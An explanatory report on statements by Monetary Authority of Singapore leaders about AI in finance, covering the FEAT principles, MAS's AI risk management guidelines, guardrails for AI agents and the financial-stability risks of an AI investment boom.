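# What leaders of the Monetary Authority of Singapore have said about AI risk and innovation

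## MAS, its leaders and the record of their statements

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank. It also supervises banks, insurers, asset managers and payment firms, and has a legal duty to develop Singapore as a financial centre. In many other countries, separate bodies do these jobs. MAS began work in 1971. According to the National Archives of Singapore's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, the Government decided in April 1977 to give it responsibility for regulating insurance, and it took over regulation of the securities industry in September 1984.

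Artificial intelligence (AI) entered MAS's published policy in 2018, when MAS released principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in the use of AI, as Chia Der Jiun recalled in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2023/2024* (2024). Chia, the managing director of MAS, and his colleagues use "AI" to mean several things. Banks have for years used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, for jobs such as flagging a transfer that looks like a scam. Generative AI produces text, images, speech or computer code on request, so a bank might use it to summarise a long document. An AI agent takes actions on behalf of a person or firm. In *Creating the future of finance*, Chia (2025) gave the examples of an agent that takes a credit application from underwriting to approval and one that handles a standard insurance claim from start to finish. He also mentioned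 agents that gather information and make transactions for consumers.

### Three jobs, and which one comes first

The Law Revision Commission's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1999), in the version in force in August 2021, governs MAS. Section 4 gives MAS four objects: to keep prices stable, to foster a sound and reputable financial centre and financial stability, to manage the official foreign reserves prudently, and to grow Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre. The capacities in which MAS's leaders talk about AI match all of these objects except managing the reserves.

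As central bankers, MAS leaders care about AI because it can affect growth, prices and markets. Chia said in 2024 that prices may rise more slowly if AI lets firms produce more with the same workers, but he called the effect still uncertain. If investors put large sums into AI and then lose confidence in it, the losses could spread and threaten financial stability, which is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through shocks. Financial stability concerns the whole system, so one badly run bank can fail without threatening it. In his 2025 speech, Chia gave an example of trouble that did spread. In 2008, money market funds that fell below their promised value triggered runs on other funds.

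As supervisors, MAS leaders look at a firm's conduct (how it treats its customers) and its soundness (whether it can meet its obligations when something goes wrong). They usually call the limits, checks and controls around an AI system "guardrails". Examples include a cap on what an agent may spend and a rule that a person must approve certain decisions. To describe how strict guardrails should be, they often use the phrase "risk-proportionate regulation", which means that requirements get stricter as the potential harm gets larger or more probable.

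The phrase can mean lighter rules as well as heavier ones. In *Opening remarks* to a UBS investment conference, Chia (2026) applied it to private banking, where firms opening accounts had gone beyond what MAS and international standards required. MAS issued a circular that day to help them avoid unnecessary steps in checking where a client's wealth came from. Chia expected the median time to open an account to fall from about six weeks to within a month. By the same logic, an AI agent that moves customers' money would face far more control than a tool that summarises memos. MAS sets numerical limits in some areas, such as the rule that disruptions to a bank's critical systems should not exceed four hours in any 12 months. For AI, Chia opted in 2025 for principles-based guidelines.

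MAS's leaders promote Singapore as a financial centre, so they want firms to adopt AI and to do the work there. Chia's predecessor, Ravi Menon, dates the wider effort in financial technology, or fintech, to 2015. In *Opening Remarks by Ravi Menon* (2024), he listed a S$225 million fund and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under relaxed rules. By November 2025, Chia counted more than 1,800 fintech firms in Singapore and over thirty financial institutions with AI centres there. Most recently, MAS created a body to speed up the adoption of new financial technologies. MAS announced it in June 2026, and it started work that November, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

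Because MAS both promotes the financial centre and supervises its firms, it might go easy on firms it ought to restrain. Parliament addressed this in 2017 by requiring MAS, from 15 August that year, to put soundness and financial stability ahead of the centre's growth. It is hard to say how much this ranking affects MAS's decisions, since it matters only when MAS concludes that the two objects conflict, and its leaders tend to present them as supporting each other. In the UBS speech, Chia named safety, stability and trust as key attributes of the centre, which makes careful supervision part of its appeal. He also spoke in all three capacities in that speech, discussing the AI boom as a driver of world growth and a source of uncertainty, risk-proportionate rules, and a financial centre "among the leaders in AI adoption". A speaker's job title is therefore a fairly weak guide to the role in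 which they are speaking, and it is better to judge each passage separately.

### The chairman, the managing directors and the fintech chiefs

Chia, whom headlines call the "MAS chief", is its managing director, not its chairman. Under the Act, a board of directors is responsible for MAS's policy and general administration. The President appoints the board's chairman on the Cabinet's recommendation, and the chairman calls its meetings and has the casting vote. The managing director also sits on the board but is an employee, whom the President appoints after advice from the Public Service Commission. He runs MAS from day to day, may exercise all its powers, and answers to the board.

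The chairman in 2026, Gan Kim Yong, is also Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Energy, Trade and Industry (Trade). Mondo Visione's *Changes To Monetary Authority Of Singapore Board Of Directors* (2026) reproduces the MAS release extending his chairmanship to 31 May 2029 and Chia's term to 31 May 2028. When Gan speaks at a MAS event, he also speaks for the government. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026), he announced the "National AI Missions for Financial Services", a national programme that a managing director would be unlikely to launch alone. Chia speaks for MAS, which has to write the rules and check that firms follow them.

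Menon ran MAS from 2011 until the end of 2023, longer than any other managing director. According to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2023), he joined MAS in 1987 and spent 16 years there working on monetary policy, forecasting and bank regulation. He moved to the finance ministry in 2003 and later became the top civil servant at the trade ministry. He retired on 1 January 2024, after 36 years in public service.

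Chia took over the same day, having been managing director-designate since 1 November 2023. He joined MAS in 2004, spent two years at the International Monetary Fund from 2011, and became deputy managing director in May 2019 before leaving for the manpower ministry in October 2020. The South China Morning Post reported that his first term would run to 31 May 2026. Both men are career officials with a background in economics or administration rather than technology.

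The post of chief fintech officer is newer and more junior, and Sopnendu Mohanty was the first to hold it. He had spent 12 years at Citibank, most recently running its consumer innovation labs, according to WatersTechnology's *Singapore's MAS Appoints Former Citi Head To Lead New Fintech Group*. He started at MAS in August 2015, according to *Mr Sopnendu Mohanty*, a profile from Singapore's science agency, A*STAR, and stepped down on 1 February 2025.

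Kenneth Gay succeeded him that day, after serving as designate from 6 November 2024. Gay had worked at MAS for more than 20 years. His profile for the Point Zero Forum, a finance conference in Zurich, lists work in enforcement, financial stability surveillance and the department that sets capital standards for banks, followed by a post developing MAS's own data and AI systems. SGDI's *Fintech and Innovation Group*, an entry in the government's staff directory, lists his group's responsibilities as "regulatory policies and development strategies" for technology, which combine two of MAS's jobs. Under the Act, officers who exercise the managing director's powers do so under his direction and control, so Gay's remarks carry less authority than Chia's on anything outside Gay's own programmes.

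### Menon and Mohanty after MAS

Both former officials now lead the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), which MAS set up on 30 October 2024. Menon chairs it, and Mohanty became its group chief executive on the day he left his MAS post.

GFTN grew out of the Singapore FinTech Festival, a yearly conference that MAS first hosted in 2016 and now draws about 65,000 people. In 2021 MAS created a not-for-profit company, Elevandi, to run the festival and similar events abroad. GFTN later replaced Elevandi. GFTN (2024) describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation with four businesses: conferences, advice to governments and firms, digital platforms for small companies, and an investment fund for technology start-ups.

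GFTN remains closely tied to MAS. Leong Sing Chiong, a deputy managing director of MAS, became one of GFTN's two deputy chairmen. According to the MAS release in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Setup Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN)* (2024), Mohanty stayed on as an adviser to the MAS group he used to run, and GFTN works with MAS on policy discussions about payments, AI and quantum computing. Menon became GFTN's chairman while serving as Singapore's Ambassador for Climate Action, a government role.

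Menon and Mohanty do not speak for MAS when they warn about AI today, but each leads an organisation that MAS founded and that earns part of its income from interest in financial technology. If anything, that would push them towards optimism, so their warnings are somewhat more telling than their enthusiasm. Section 14A of the Act also limits what they can say, because it forbids former directors and staff to disclose information from their duties without authority. The penalty is a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both.

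### What each kind of statement commits MAS to

MAS binds banks through regulations, notices and directions, while its guidelines set out what supervisors expect. A speech does not bind banks, but it can commit MAS to publishing a document or starting a project. Such commitments appear much more often in some kinds of record than in others.

MAS leaders make their firmest commitments in prepared speeches. MAS posts the texts, and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reprints many of them. The most important sentences use "MAS will" followed by something an outsider can check. On 13 November 2025, Chia said that MAS would publish draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management that day. The wording had become firmer over 16 months. In July 2024 MAS was "considering supervisory guidance next year", by July 2025 it was developing guidelines, and in November it released a draft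 for comment. Target dates are less firm. In 2024 Chia expected an industry handbook on AI governance to be final in 2025. In November 2025 the industry group published a version for executives, and Chia promised the detailed document for 2026. Prepared speeches can also be inconsistent on small facts. Menon said some 13,000 people attended the first festival, and a year later Chia said 11,000.

MAS's briefings on its annual report, held each July, contain the most data. Chia divided the 2024 briefing into central banking, development and regulation, and *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (Chia, 2026) has the same three parts. The figures about the past, such as the share of retail accounts affected by scams in 2023 (under 1%), are more reliable than the forecasts. In 2024 Chia expected core inflation of around 2% the next year, but the condition "barring further shocks" meant that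 MAS could not be held to that number.

Press releases usually state commitments in the body and use quotations to set the tone. The body of the October 2024 release gave the dates on which Mohanty would leave and Gay would start. Chia was quoted thanking Mohanty and looking forward to Gay's work on payments, tokenisation (turning assets into digital tokens that people can trade), AI and quantum applications. The quotation gives a fair idea of Gay's brief but contains no promise.

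Interviews and panels show how a leader thinks when someone else picks the questions, but they seldom commit MAS to anything new, and the published versions are often edited. *MAS' Fintech Vision* (Chia, 2024), for example, is an "edited transcript" of an on-stage conversation with a broadcaster. In *AI should not lead to a winner-takes-all scenario* (Tan, 2026), a newspaper interview, Chia set out an aim for competition between large and small firms, though such an aim may be hard to measure. Panels can leave even less of a record. The Point Zero Forum's programme lists Gay for a session on who is responsible when AI agents trade, approve credit and move funds, but it includes none of his answers.

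News reports of speeches appear quickly, but their headlines pick out only part of what was said. MAS's own summary of Chia (2026), *Advancing the Future of Finance*, covers two subjects, tokenised markets and safe AI agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) led with one piece of advice to consumers. *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime* (Chiang, 2026), published a day earlier, covered Gan's announcement more fully.

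Remarks that MAS leaders make after leaving office do not commit MAS to anything, but newspapers can make this unclear by reporting them alongside comments from serving officials. For example, *Banks, wealth managers must curb AI agents' autonomy over clients' money* (Tan, 2026) reported Menon's call for strict limits on AI agents together with comments from Alvin Tan, a serving Minister of State. Menon had left office, so only the minister could speak for the government.

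The main statements up to November 2026, along with the MAS launches they refer to, are these:

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MAS | Release of the FEAT principles | Publication |
| 2023 | MAS | Start of Project MindForge, an industry group on AI risk | Project launch |
| 18 July 2024 | Chia | Annual report 2023/2024 | Briefing with data |
| 30 October 2024 | Menon | Launch of GFTN | Address after leaving office |
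| 7 November 2024 | Chia | Singapore FinTech Festival | On-stage interview |
| July 2025 | Chia | Annual report 2024/2025 | Briefing with data |
| 13 November 2025 | Chia | Singapore FinTech Festival | Prepared address |
| 25 May 2026 | Chia | UBS Asian Investment Conference | Prepared address |
| June 2026 | MAS | Announcement of the Future of Finance Institute | Project launch |
| 28 July 2026 | Chia | Annual report 2025/2026 | Briefing with data |
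| 11 November 2026 | Chia, to Tan | *The Business Times* | Press interview |
| 17 November 2026 | Menon, in Tan | HSBC wealth investment summit | Address after leaving office |
| 18 November 2026 | Gan | Singapore FinTech Festival | Prepared address by the chairman |
| 19 November 2026 | Chia | Singapore FinTech Festival | Prepared address |

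## Speeches on trust and the responsible use of AI

### Menon's argument from trust

Menon made his fullest case for responsible AI in *Can the three musketeers click?*, a lecture at the Bank of France in Paris on 14 May 2019 (Menon, 2019). He compared finance, technology and trust to the heroes of Dumas's novel. He began by saying that banks faced slower growth, tighter regulation and stronger competition. Customers who found banks cumbersome were turning to technology firms, he said, so finance needed technology to keep up.

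Menon said that technology could improve service, strengthen risk management and cut costs. JP Morgan, he said, had used machine learning to cut the review of loan contracts from 360,000 working hours to seconds. But technology also depends on customers trusting that their money and data are safe. He saw attacks on computer systems, data leaks, and the misuse of data analytics and AI as threats to that trust. He argued that firms would not get the "social license" to apply AI widely unless the public trusted them to use it responsibly. A social license is the public's willingness to accept a practice, which it can withdraw without any change in the law.

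To earn this trust, Menon said, firms had to address four areas:

- Privacy: keeping personal data confidential.
- Explainability: avoiding the "black box", a system whose users cannot tell how it reached a result.
- Accountability: holding humans ultimately responsible for what self-learning machines decide.
- Acceptability of outcomes: minimising unconscious bias, social exclusion and ethically unacceptable consequences.

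The last of these is the most demanding, because a bank could protect its data, explain its model and name a responsible manager, and still exclude people from borrowing in a way the public would not accept.

The argument is plausible, but Menon offered no evidence for its central claim that distrust holds back the use of AI. The argument is strongest for uses that customers notice. JP Morgan, for example, had little need for public approval to use software to read its contracts. The argument is also stronger for the industry than for any single bank, because one bank's scandal can turn the public against careful banks too, which gives a regulator a reason to set common standards.

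One of Menon's examples shows how hard it is to satisfy his four areas. Earlier in the lecture, he praised a system from the Chinese insurer Ping An that looks for signs of lying in loan applicants' facial expressions. Ping An built it on 30,000 videos of real lending cases and said it had helped cut credit losses by 60%. A rejected applicant might ask what in their face had counted against them, and the lender would probably struggle to answer. Menon did not return to the example when he discussed explainability.

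He had been blunter six months earlier, at the Singapore FinTech Festival. In *Singapore FinTech*, Menon (2018) said "We cannot hide behind the black box" and that humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions that AI drives. He also wanted outcomes to be "free of bias", which he softened in Paris to minimising bias. The Paris goal is more realistic, since a model that learns from past lending will pick up some of the habits of past lenders. Menon also mentioned in the 2018 speech that MAS was inviting proposals for research on explainable AI, so he was asking banks for explainability while researchers were still working out how to achieve it.

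Menon has continued to make the point about accountability since leaving MAS. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quoted him asking why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager. If a person has to answer for what the agent does, it makes sense for the agent's limits to be at least as tight as that person's.

### The FEAT principles and a refused loan

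Menon released the FEAT principles, which MAS had developed with the industry, in the 2018 speech. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* puts their number at 14, under four headings.

Four principles concern fairness. A firm should not let AI-driven decisions systematically disadvantage any person or group unless it can justify doing so. All lending puts some people at a disadvantage, such as those with low incomes, and the principle allows this if the bank has a good reason. A firm should also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. It should regularly check its data and models for accuracy and unintended bias, and review the decisions to confirm that the models behave as intended.

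Under the two ethics principles, a firm's use of AI should fit its own ethical standards and codes of conduct, and its AI-driven decisions should meet at least the standards it sets for human decisions. Because both principles rely on the firm's own standards, they require little of a firm whose code is weak.

Accountability has five principles. Inside the firm, someone with the proper authority should approve the use of AI, management and the board should know about it, and the firm should answer for models it buys as well as those it builds. Outside the firm, customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. The reviewer should consider any relevant, verified information the customer adds.

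Under the three transparency principles, a firm should tell customers in general terms that it uses AI. If customers ask, it should also explain what data it used about them, how the data affected the decision, and what the decision could mean for them.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a S$20,000 loan to a self-employed courier. Her income varies from month to month, she has borrowed little before, and the model also uses her age. The bank has to justify using age. If the model refuses self-employed people much more often than employees, the bank has to justify that gap too. Evidence that irregular income predicts missed payments would probably justify the gap. But if couriers repay as reliably as employees on similar incomes, that justification fails and the bank should correct the model.

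The bank is responsible for the decision, even if it bought the model from another company. The courier can appeal, and if she sends verified records of two years' earnings, the reviewer should consider them. If she asks why she was turned down, the bank might tell her that large swings in her monthly income lowered her score, which she could do something about, but it would not have to hand over the model. If she doesn't ask, she may learn only that the bank turned her down.

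Seven years later, firms were still unsure about several of these points. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, or ASIFMA (2026), is a trade body whose roughly 150 members include banks, asset managers and law firms. In January 2026 it asked MAS what firms must tell customers when they use AI, whether they must mention particular data, and what form a complaints channel should take. It also asked which attributes count as "protected" in Singapore and how to treat proxies, which are data that stand in for such an attribute, as an address may for ethnicity. The courier's bank would need all of these answers to be confident that it had treated her properly.

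### Chia and Chee on guardrails and speed

By November 2025, many financial institutions were using AI, and Chia spoke more about running the technology well than about public permission. At that month's festival, he said MAS wanted firms to adopt AI "productively and safely" and described work in four areas.

MAS is working on four fronts, and most of this work is meant to help firms use more AI. The first is to base advanced AI work in Singapore. Chia announced BuildFin.ai, which brings technology providers and research institutes together with financial institutions to work on shared problems. They will begin with software to transcribe Singlish, the local form of English, and conversations that mix it with other languages and dialects, because existing language models handle them poorly. The second is wider adoption, where MAS helps less advanced firms learn from others through a programme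 called PathFin.ai. The third is governance, and the fourth is skills, for which MAS has published a map of how generative AI will change particular jobs in finance.

Chia also called the strength of a firm's controls one of the key factors in how fast it adopts AI and how much autonomy it allows. If an insurer's AI agent handles 1,000 small claims a day and the insurer cannot tell when the agent is wrong, staff have to check all 1,000 and the agent saves little work. With a cap on payments, an alarm for unusual claims and a daily check of 50 random claims, the insurer could let the agent settle most claims alone.

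Chia said that MAS "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation". It first studied the risks with the industry through Project MindForge and then drafted its guidelines. There is a good case for this order, because detailed rules written in 2018 would have suited the credit-scoring models of the day and probably missed generative AI. But while MAS was studying the risks, customers such as the courier had to rely largely on controls that firms chose for themselves.

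Chia ended by comparing AI to the Mississippi River, which opened the American interior to farming and trade, but which people needed levees and floodwalls to live with. He said uncontrolled AI could likewise harm consumers and threaten financial stability. Chia did not mention that levees also encourage people to build on the floodplain, so a breach does more damage than a flood would have done before. Similarly, a bank that trusts its guardrails may give an AI agent control of more money and more decisions, and so lose more if the guardrails fail.

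A month earlier, Chee Hong Tat, a government minister and the deputy chairman of MAS, had defended the coming guidelines on other grounds. In *Speech*, an address at a finance industry awards evening, Chee (2025) argued that clearer expectations would give firms "the confidence to experiment and innovate with AI". Firms had told MAS that they wanted to avoid breaking rules as they used AI in more of their business. A bank that does not know what its supervisor wants may shelve a useful tool or add unnecessary checks, much as private banks had done when opening accounts. Chee mentioned a Bank of Singapore tool that drafts reports on where clients' wealth came from, which cut the work from ten days to one hour. These reports help banks guard against money laundering, so a bank would want to know what MAS expects before relying on such a tool.

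It is hard for MAS to be both clear and flexible, though. Firms had asked for clarity, but Chia offered principles, which leave a lot to judgement. The industry itself wants both. ASIFMA asked MAS to explain when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI, but in the same paragraph warned against thresholds that would restrict firms' own judgement.

### Where safety and innovation conflict

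Menon, Chia and Chee all treat safety and innovation as supporting each other, and for many controls that is right. Testing a model before launch catches faults while they are still easy to fix. Some AI tools are themselves safety measures, such as the machine learning that OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses to spot fraudulent transfers in time to recover the money.

Other controls mostly require time or money, and ASIFMA listed several. MAS's draft guidelines called for an inventory of all AI use. ASIFMA said that recording full details of every use would create an "immense operational burden" and put firms off adopting new tools. It saw no need for a dedicated AI committee at firms with large AI risks, since most already have committees that could do the job. It wanted firms to be able to launch small, low-risk tools before they had finished testing. It also doubted that every system could have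 a "kill switch" to turn it off at once.

ASIFMA has an interest in making the burden sound heavy, and it gave no cost figures. Still, its point about the inventory is believable for minor tools. If a program saves one team two hours a month, a day of paperwork cancels out several months of savings.

MAS has reason to issue guidelines because banks may not invest enough in AI safety on their own. The bank pays for a control, but other people often get the benefit. For example, a lender that skips a fairness test saves money, while the applicants it wrongly refuses bear the loss, usually without knowing it. Requiring the test makes AI slower and more expensive for the lender, but can still be worthwhile.

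Neither Chia nor Chee named a control that MAS would insist on even if it slowed adoption. Menon came closer in Paris when he refused to lower standards, citing the 2008 financial crisis, though he admitted that risk management and compliance had become major costs for banks and had slowed their processes. He proposed using technology to make compliance cheaper. This helps where software can do the checking, but not where a rule requires a person to make the decision.

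### From principles to the Guidelines on AI Risk Management

In Paris, Menon described the FEAT principles as "not prescriptive". They were an industry consensus that firms could refer to when writing their own policies. One could object that principles without penalties do not bind firms. If a bank ignored an appeal, FEAT alone would give the person who made it no way to force a reply.

MAS has since gone beyond the FEAT principles with its Guidelines on AI Risk Management. It closed the consultation on the November 2025 draft on 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS meant the guidelines to complement those principles, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains, so the principles still apply.

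The draft had four parts, according to the MAS release carried by Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The first was oversight, which Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes as a job for the board and senior management. The second was systems and policies for managing risk, under which a firm would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The third was controls over the whole life of an AI system, including data selection, fairness tests and monitoring after launch. The fourth was the skills and computing capacity that a firm needs.

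The courier's bank would have to rate its lending model high for impact. If no person reviewed the refusals, it would also have to rate the model high for reliance. MAS would then expect thorough testing and monitoring.

ASIFMA supported this general approach but disagreed with many of the details. Most of its members did not want complexity to be a main measure of risk, because a simple model can seriously harm clients while a complex internal tool does very little harm. The point about harm is fair, but complexity also makes mistakes harder to notice, which is a reason to keep it in the rating. ASIFMA also asked MAS to phase in the more demanding requirements.

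MAS agreed to phase in the guidelines. The draft had proposed a 12-month transition. Under the final version, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reported that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS told the press that respondents had shown "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. ASIFMA's letter is consistent with this, but MAS's summary omits how much of the detail ASIFMA's members disliked.

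Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four key expectations of firms: strengthen oversight with clear accountability, manage risks throughout the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the guidelines to cover only third-party AI that a firm itself buys, and to leave out AI that suppliers use in their own work. They argued that a firm cannot test or monitor a system that runs entirely inside another company, and that suppliers should be accountable for what they control. But according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), MAS holds firms accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

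For the courier, this means the bank could not blame a supplier whose overnight update made the model refuse more people like her. MAS's position is practical because it supervises the bank and generally does not supervise the companies that develop AI models. It also gives banks a reason to demand contracts that require suppliers to share test results and give notice of model changes. A large bank can probably get these terms, but a small payment firm that buys from one of the biggest AI developers may have to accept the standard contract and carry a risk it can barely inspect.

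The Guidelines only partly answer the objection about penalties. In its general explanation of its regulatory instruments, MAS says that failing to follow guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty. But how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's overall risk, and a firm that MAS considers risky can expect closer supervision, which banks take seriously. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but still expected "major compliance uplift exercises". That forecast may be a little high, because law firms sell advice on such exercises. The courier benefits only indirectly, since the pressure on her bank comes from its supervisor and the Guidelines give her no new claim.

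As of December 2026, no part of the Guidelines had taken effect. The first expectations will apply in October 2027, almost nine years after Menon released the FEAT principles, and the technology has changed even since the draft. ASIFMA complained that the draft still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning, and asked for more guidance on systems in which several AI agents work together. The final Guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for them.

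## Warnings based on economic and security data

The Guidelines on AI Risk Management cover the AI that financial institutions use themselves. In 2026 Chia also warned that even a bank that uses no AI could suffer from a fall in AI investment, or from criminals who use AI to break into its systems or deceive its customers. He cited many figures for the economic warning but only a few for the security warning.

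### How much depends on AI investment

In its Financial Stability Review of 5 November 2025, MAS called some share prices in technology and AI "relatively stretched", according to Bloomberg Government's *Singapore's Central Bank Joins Chorus of Tech Stock Warnings* (2025). MAS said that if investors lost faith in AI's future returns, share prices could fall sharply and more borrowers could default on private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks.

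Chia discussed the subject in three speeches over nine weeks. At the UBS conference on 25 May 2026, he said that AI-related investment had contributed half of US economic growth and that AI-related shares had produced most of the stock market's gains that year. The growth figure may be too high if it counts imported equipment, because GDP leaves out imports. If a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips from Taiwan, only $40 million adds to US GDP. Chia did not say whether his figure allowed for this.

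Chia described the boom as a race to build bigger systems and to develop models that improve themselves. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centres, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He said the race might slow if somebody wins it, or if investors demand higher returns because they no longer believe the prize justifies the cost. He thought it less likely to slow because a new technology makes the current equipment obsolete or because regulators step in.

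On 17 June, at the Lujiazui Forum, a finance conference in Shanghai, Chia said that world growth and share prices were "highly reliant on AI" and could slow sharply or reverse. In the same speech, *Reform and cooperation in global financial governance* (Chia, 2026), he noted that the average budget deficit among major advanced economies was above 5% of GDP. Governments that already borrow this much have less room to cushion a recession.

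Chia gave most of his figures on 28 July, at the briefing on MAS's annual report:

| What the figure measures | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|
| Growth in Asia's exports, 2026 to date | More than 70% (46% in 2024) |
| Value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies | Around 40% |
| Value of the MSCI EM Asia Index, which covers emerging Asian markets | More than 30% |
| New US investment-grade bonds, from borrowers with good credit ratings | Around half |
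| New US high-yield bonds, from riskier borrowers | 38% |
| New US venture capital, which funds young companies | 87% |

The export figure is AI-driven electronics' share of export growth, and their share of total exports is smaller. If a region's exports rise from $100 billion to $110 billion and electronics supply $7 billion of the increase, electronics account for 70% of the growth. Without that $7 billion, exports would have grown by 3% instead of 10%. The share can also rise because other exports are weak, which is plausible in a year of high tariffs and an energy shock.

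The stock market figure shows how a fall in AI shares would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. If firms worth 40% of an index lost a quarter of their value while the others stood still, the index would fall by 10% (40% × 25%), and somebody with S$100,000 in a fund that tracks it would lose S$10,000. The others would probably not stand still, and if they fell by 5%, the index would lose another 3%.

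Proportions like these measure how much people stand to lose if AI firms do badly, but give little indication of how likely that is. The bond figures are a little more worrying than the stock market ones, since a company has to repay its bonds even if its AI products sell poorly. "AI-connected" is also a loose label, which Chia did not define. Some of the biggest firms that build AI earn a lot from advertising or ordinary software, and would keep doing so after an AI slump.

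### A long boom or a retrenchment

Judging the probability means comparing what AI costs with what it earns. Chia thought investment was secure in the near term because customers had committed to orders and hyperscalers had strong cash flows. He was less sure about the medium term, since planned spending had outgrown the companies' cash flows and their revenue from AI. The companies would need to raise large sums from shareholders and lenders, who would want to see sales grow. Energy and chips were getting more expensive, and the leading developers faced competition from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

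Chia described two outcomes. In a long boom, AI makes many firms more productive, incomes rise and people spend more. Inflation could rise or fall, because data centres increase demand for energy and materials while higher productivity lowers production costs. Since companies build the data centres before they get most of the benefit, prices might well rise first and ease later. Central banks would have to re-estimate how much their economies can produce without overheating, and what interest rate neither speeds up nor slows growth. AI firms could repay their debts and justify their share prices, but other borrowers might have to pay higher interest. Borrowing costs have already begun to rise, according to MAS's September 2026 Financial Stability Review. AsiaOne's *Singapore's households, firms and banks financially resilient to shocks, but vigilance needed* (2026) reported MAS's view that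 AI companies and governments were issuing so much debt that bond yields had risen.

In a retrenchment, AI earns less than investors expected and hyperscalers cut their spending. Growth weakens because firms invest less and buy fewer chips, and people whose shares have fallen spend less. Chia did not say what would happen to inflation, but weaker demand would normally lower it. Lenders could lose money on businesses that were never sustainable, especially where complex financing hid weak loan terms. Credit would then become harder to get, even for firms with no connection to AI.

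MAS has since estimated how the retrenchment would affect companies listed in Singapore. The stress test in its September review assumed that their revenue would fall by up to 30% and their interest rates would rise by up to four percentage points, depending on how exposed each company was to the AI supply chain. Tan (2026) reported in *One-third of Singapore-listed firms at risk in severe AI downturn* that about 32% of the companies would be at risk under these conditions. MAS counted a company as at risk if its earnings did not cover its interest, or if it was losing cash and its reserves would cover the shortfall for less than six months.

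The two shocks together can make a firm fail MAS's test even if neither would alone. For example, a firm that earns S$10 million before interest and owes S$100 million at 4% pays S$4 million in interest, which it can easily afford. At 8% it pays S$8 million, which it can still afford, but if its earnings also drop to S$7 million, they no longer cover the interest and it fails the test.

The companies at risk in MAS's test held only about 16% of corporate debt, because many were small, and most firms withstood the shock with their earnings and cash. MAS also found that Singapore's banks had enough capital for a downturn in AI-led growth combined with tension in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026). A severe AI slump would therefore probably hurt many small companies and their workers without threatening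 the banks, unless the shock were larger than the one MAS tested.

### Is a retrenchment likely?

On 14 October, MAS forecast that activity in technology-related sectors would moderate in 2027 but remain a principal driver of Singapore's growth, according to CNA's *Singapore's AI-led economic growth set to continue in 2027* (2026). The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, wrote that stronger AI investment could lift Singapore's growth and that weaker AI demand for chips could reduce it. Profits give AI optimism some support. An official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cited "solid earnings" in October but added that "resilience is not necessarily safety", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026).

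By November, markets had come under stress over AI's future and its growing reliance on debt, according to The Business Times' *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show* (2026). This resembles the path Chia described in May, in which investors begin to doubt AI's payoff and charge more for funding. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported the Bank's warning that share prices depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits investors expected from AI.

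The European Central Bank said in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing made the real demand for AI hard to gauge. For example, a chip maker might invest $1 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the $1 billion on the investor's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Chia expected markets to look increasingly to revenue growth to justify the risks of financing AI, but deals like this make revenue a less reliable measure of demand.

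These central banks agree with Chia, but their agreement adds only modestly to the case because they are all looking at the same markets and it is their job to look for risks. None of them estimated the probability of a crash. Chia's figures are a good reason for banks to hold enough capital and for exposed firms to keep more cash, which was roughly his advice, but they are weak evidence for predicting a crash in any particular year.

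### Who gains from the boom

In May Chia also worried that growth might be "narrowly driven by AI", with most of the gains going to a few companies and sectors, little of the extra productivity reaching other countries, and workers getting less than a fair share in pay and jobs. This could happen even if the boom lasted. In July he treated uneven gains partly as a financial risk, saying that whether AI investment paid off would depend in part on how widely the gains were spread. The connection is sensible because AI developers have spent so much that they need paying customers throughout the economy, and a firm that gains nothing from AI won't keep paying for it.

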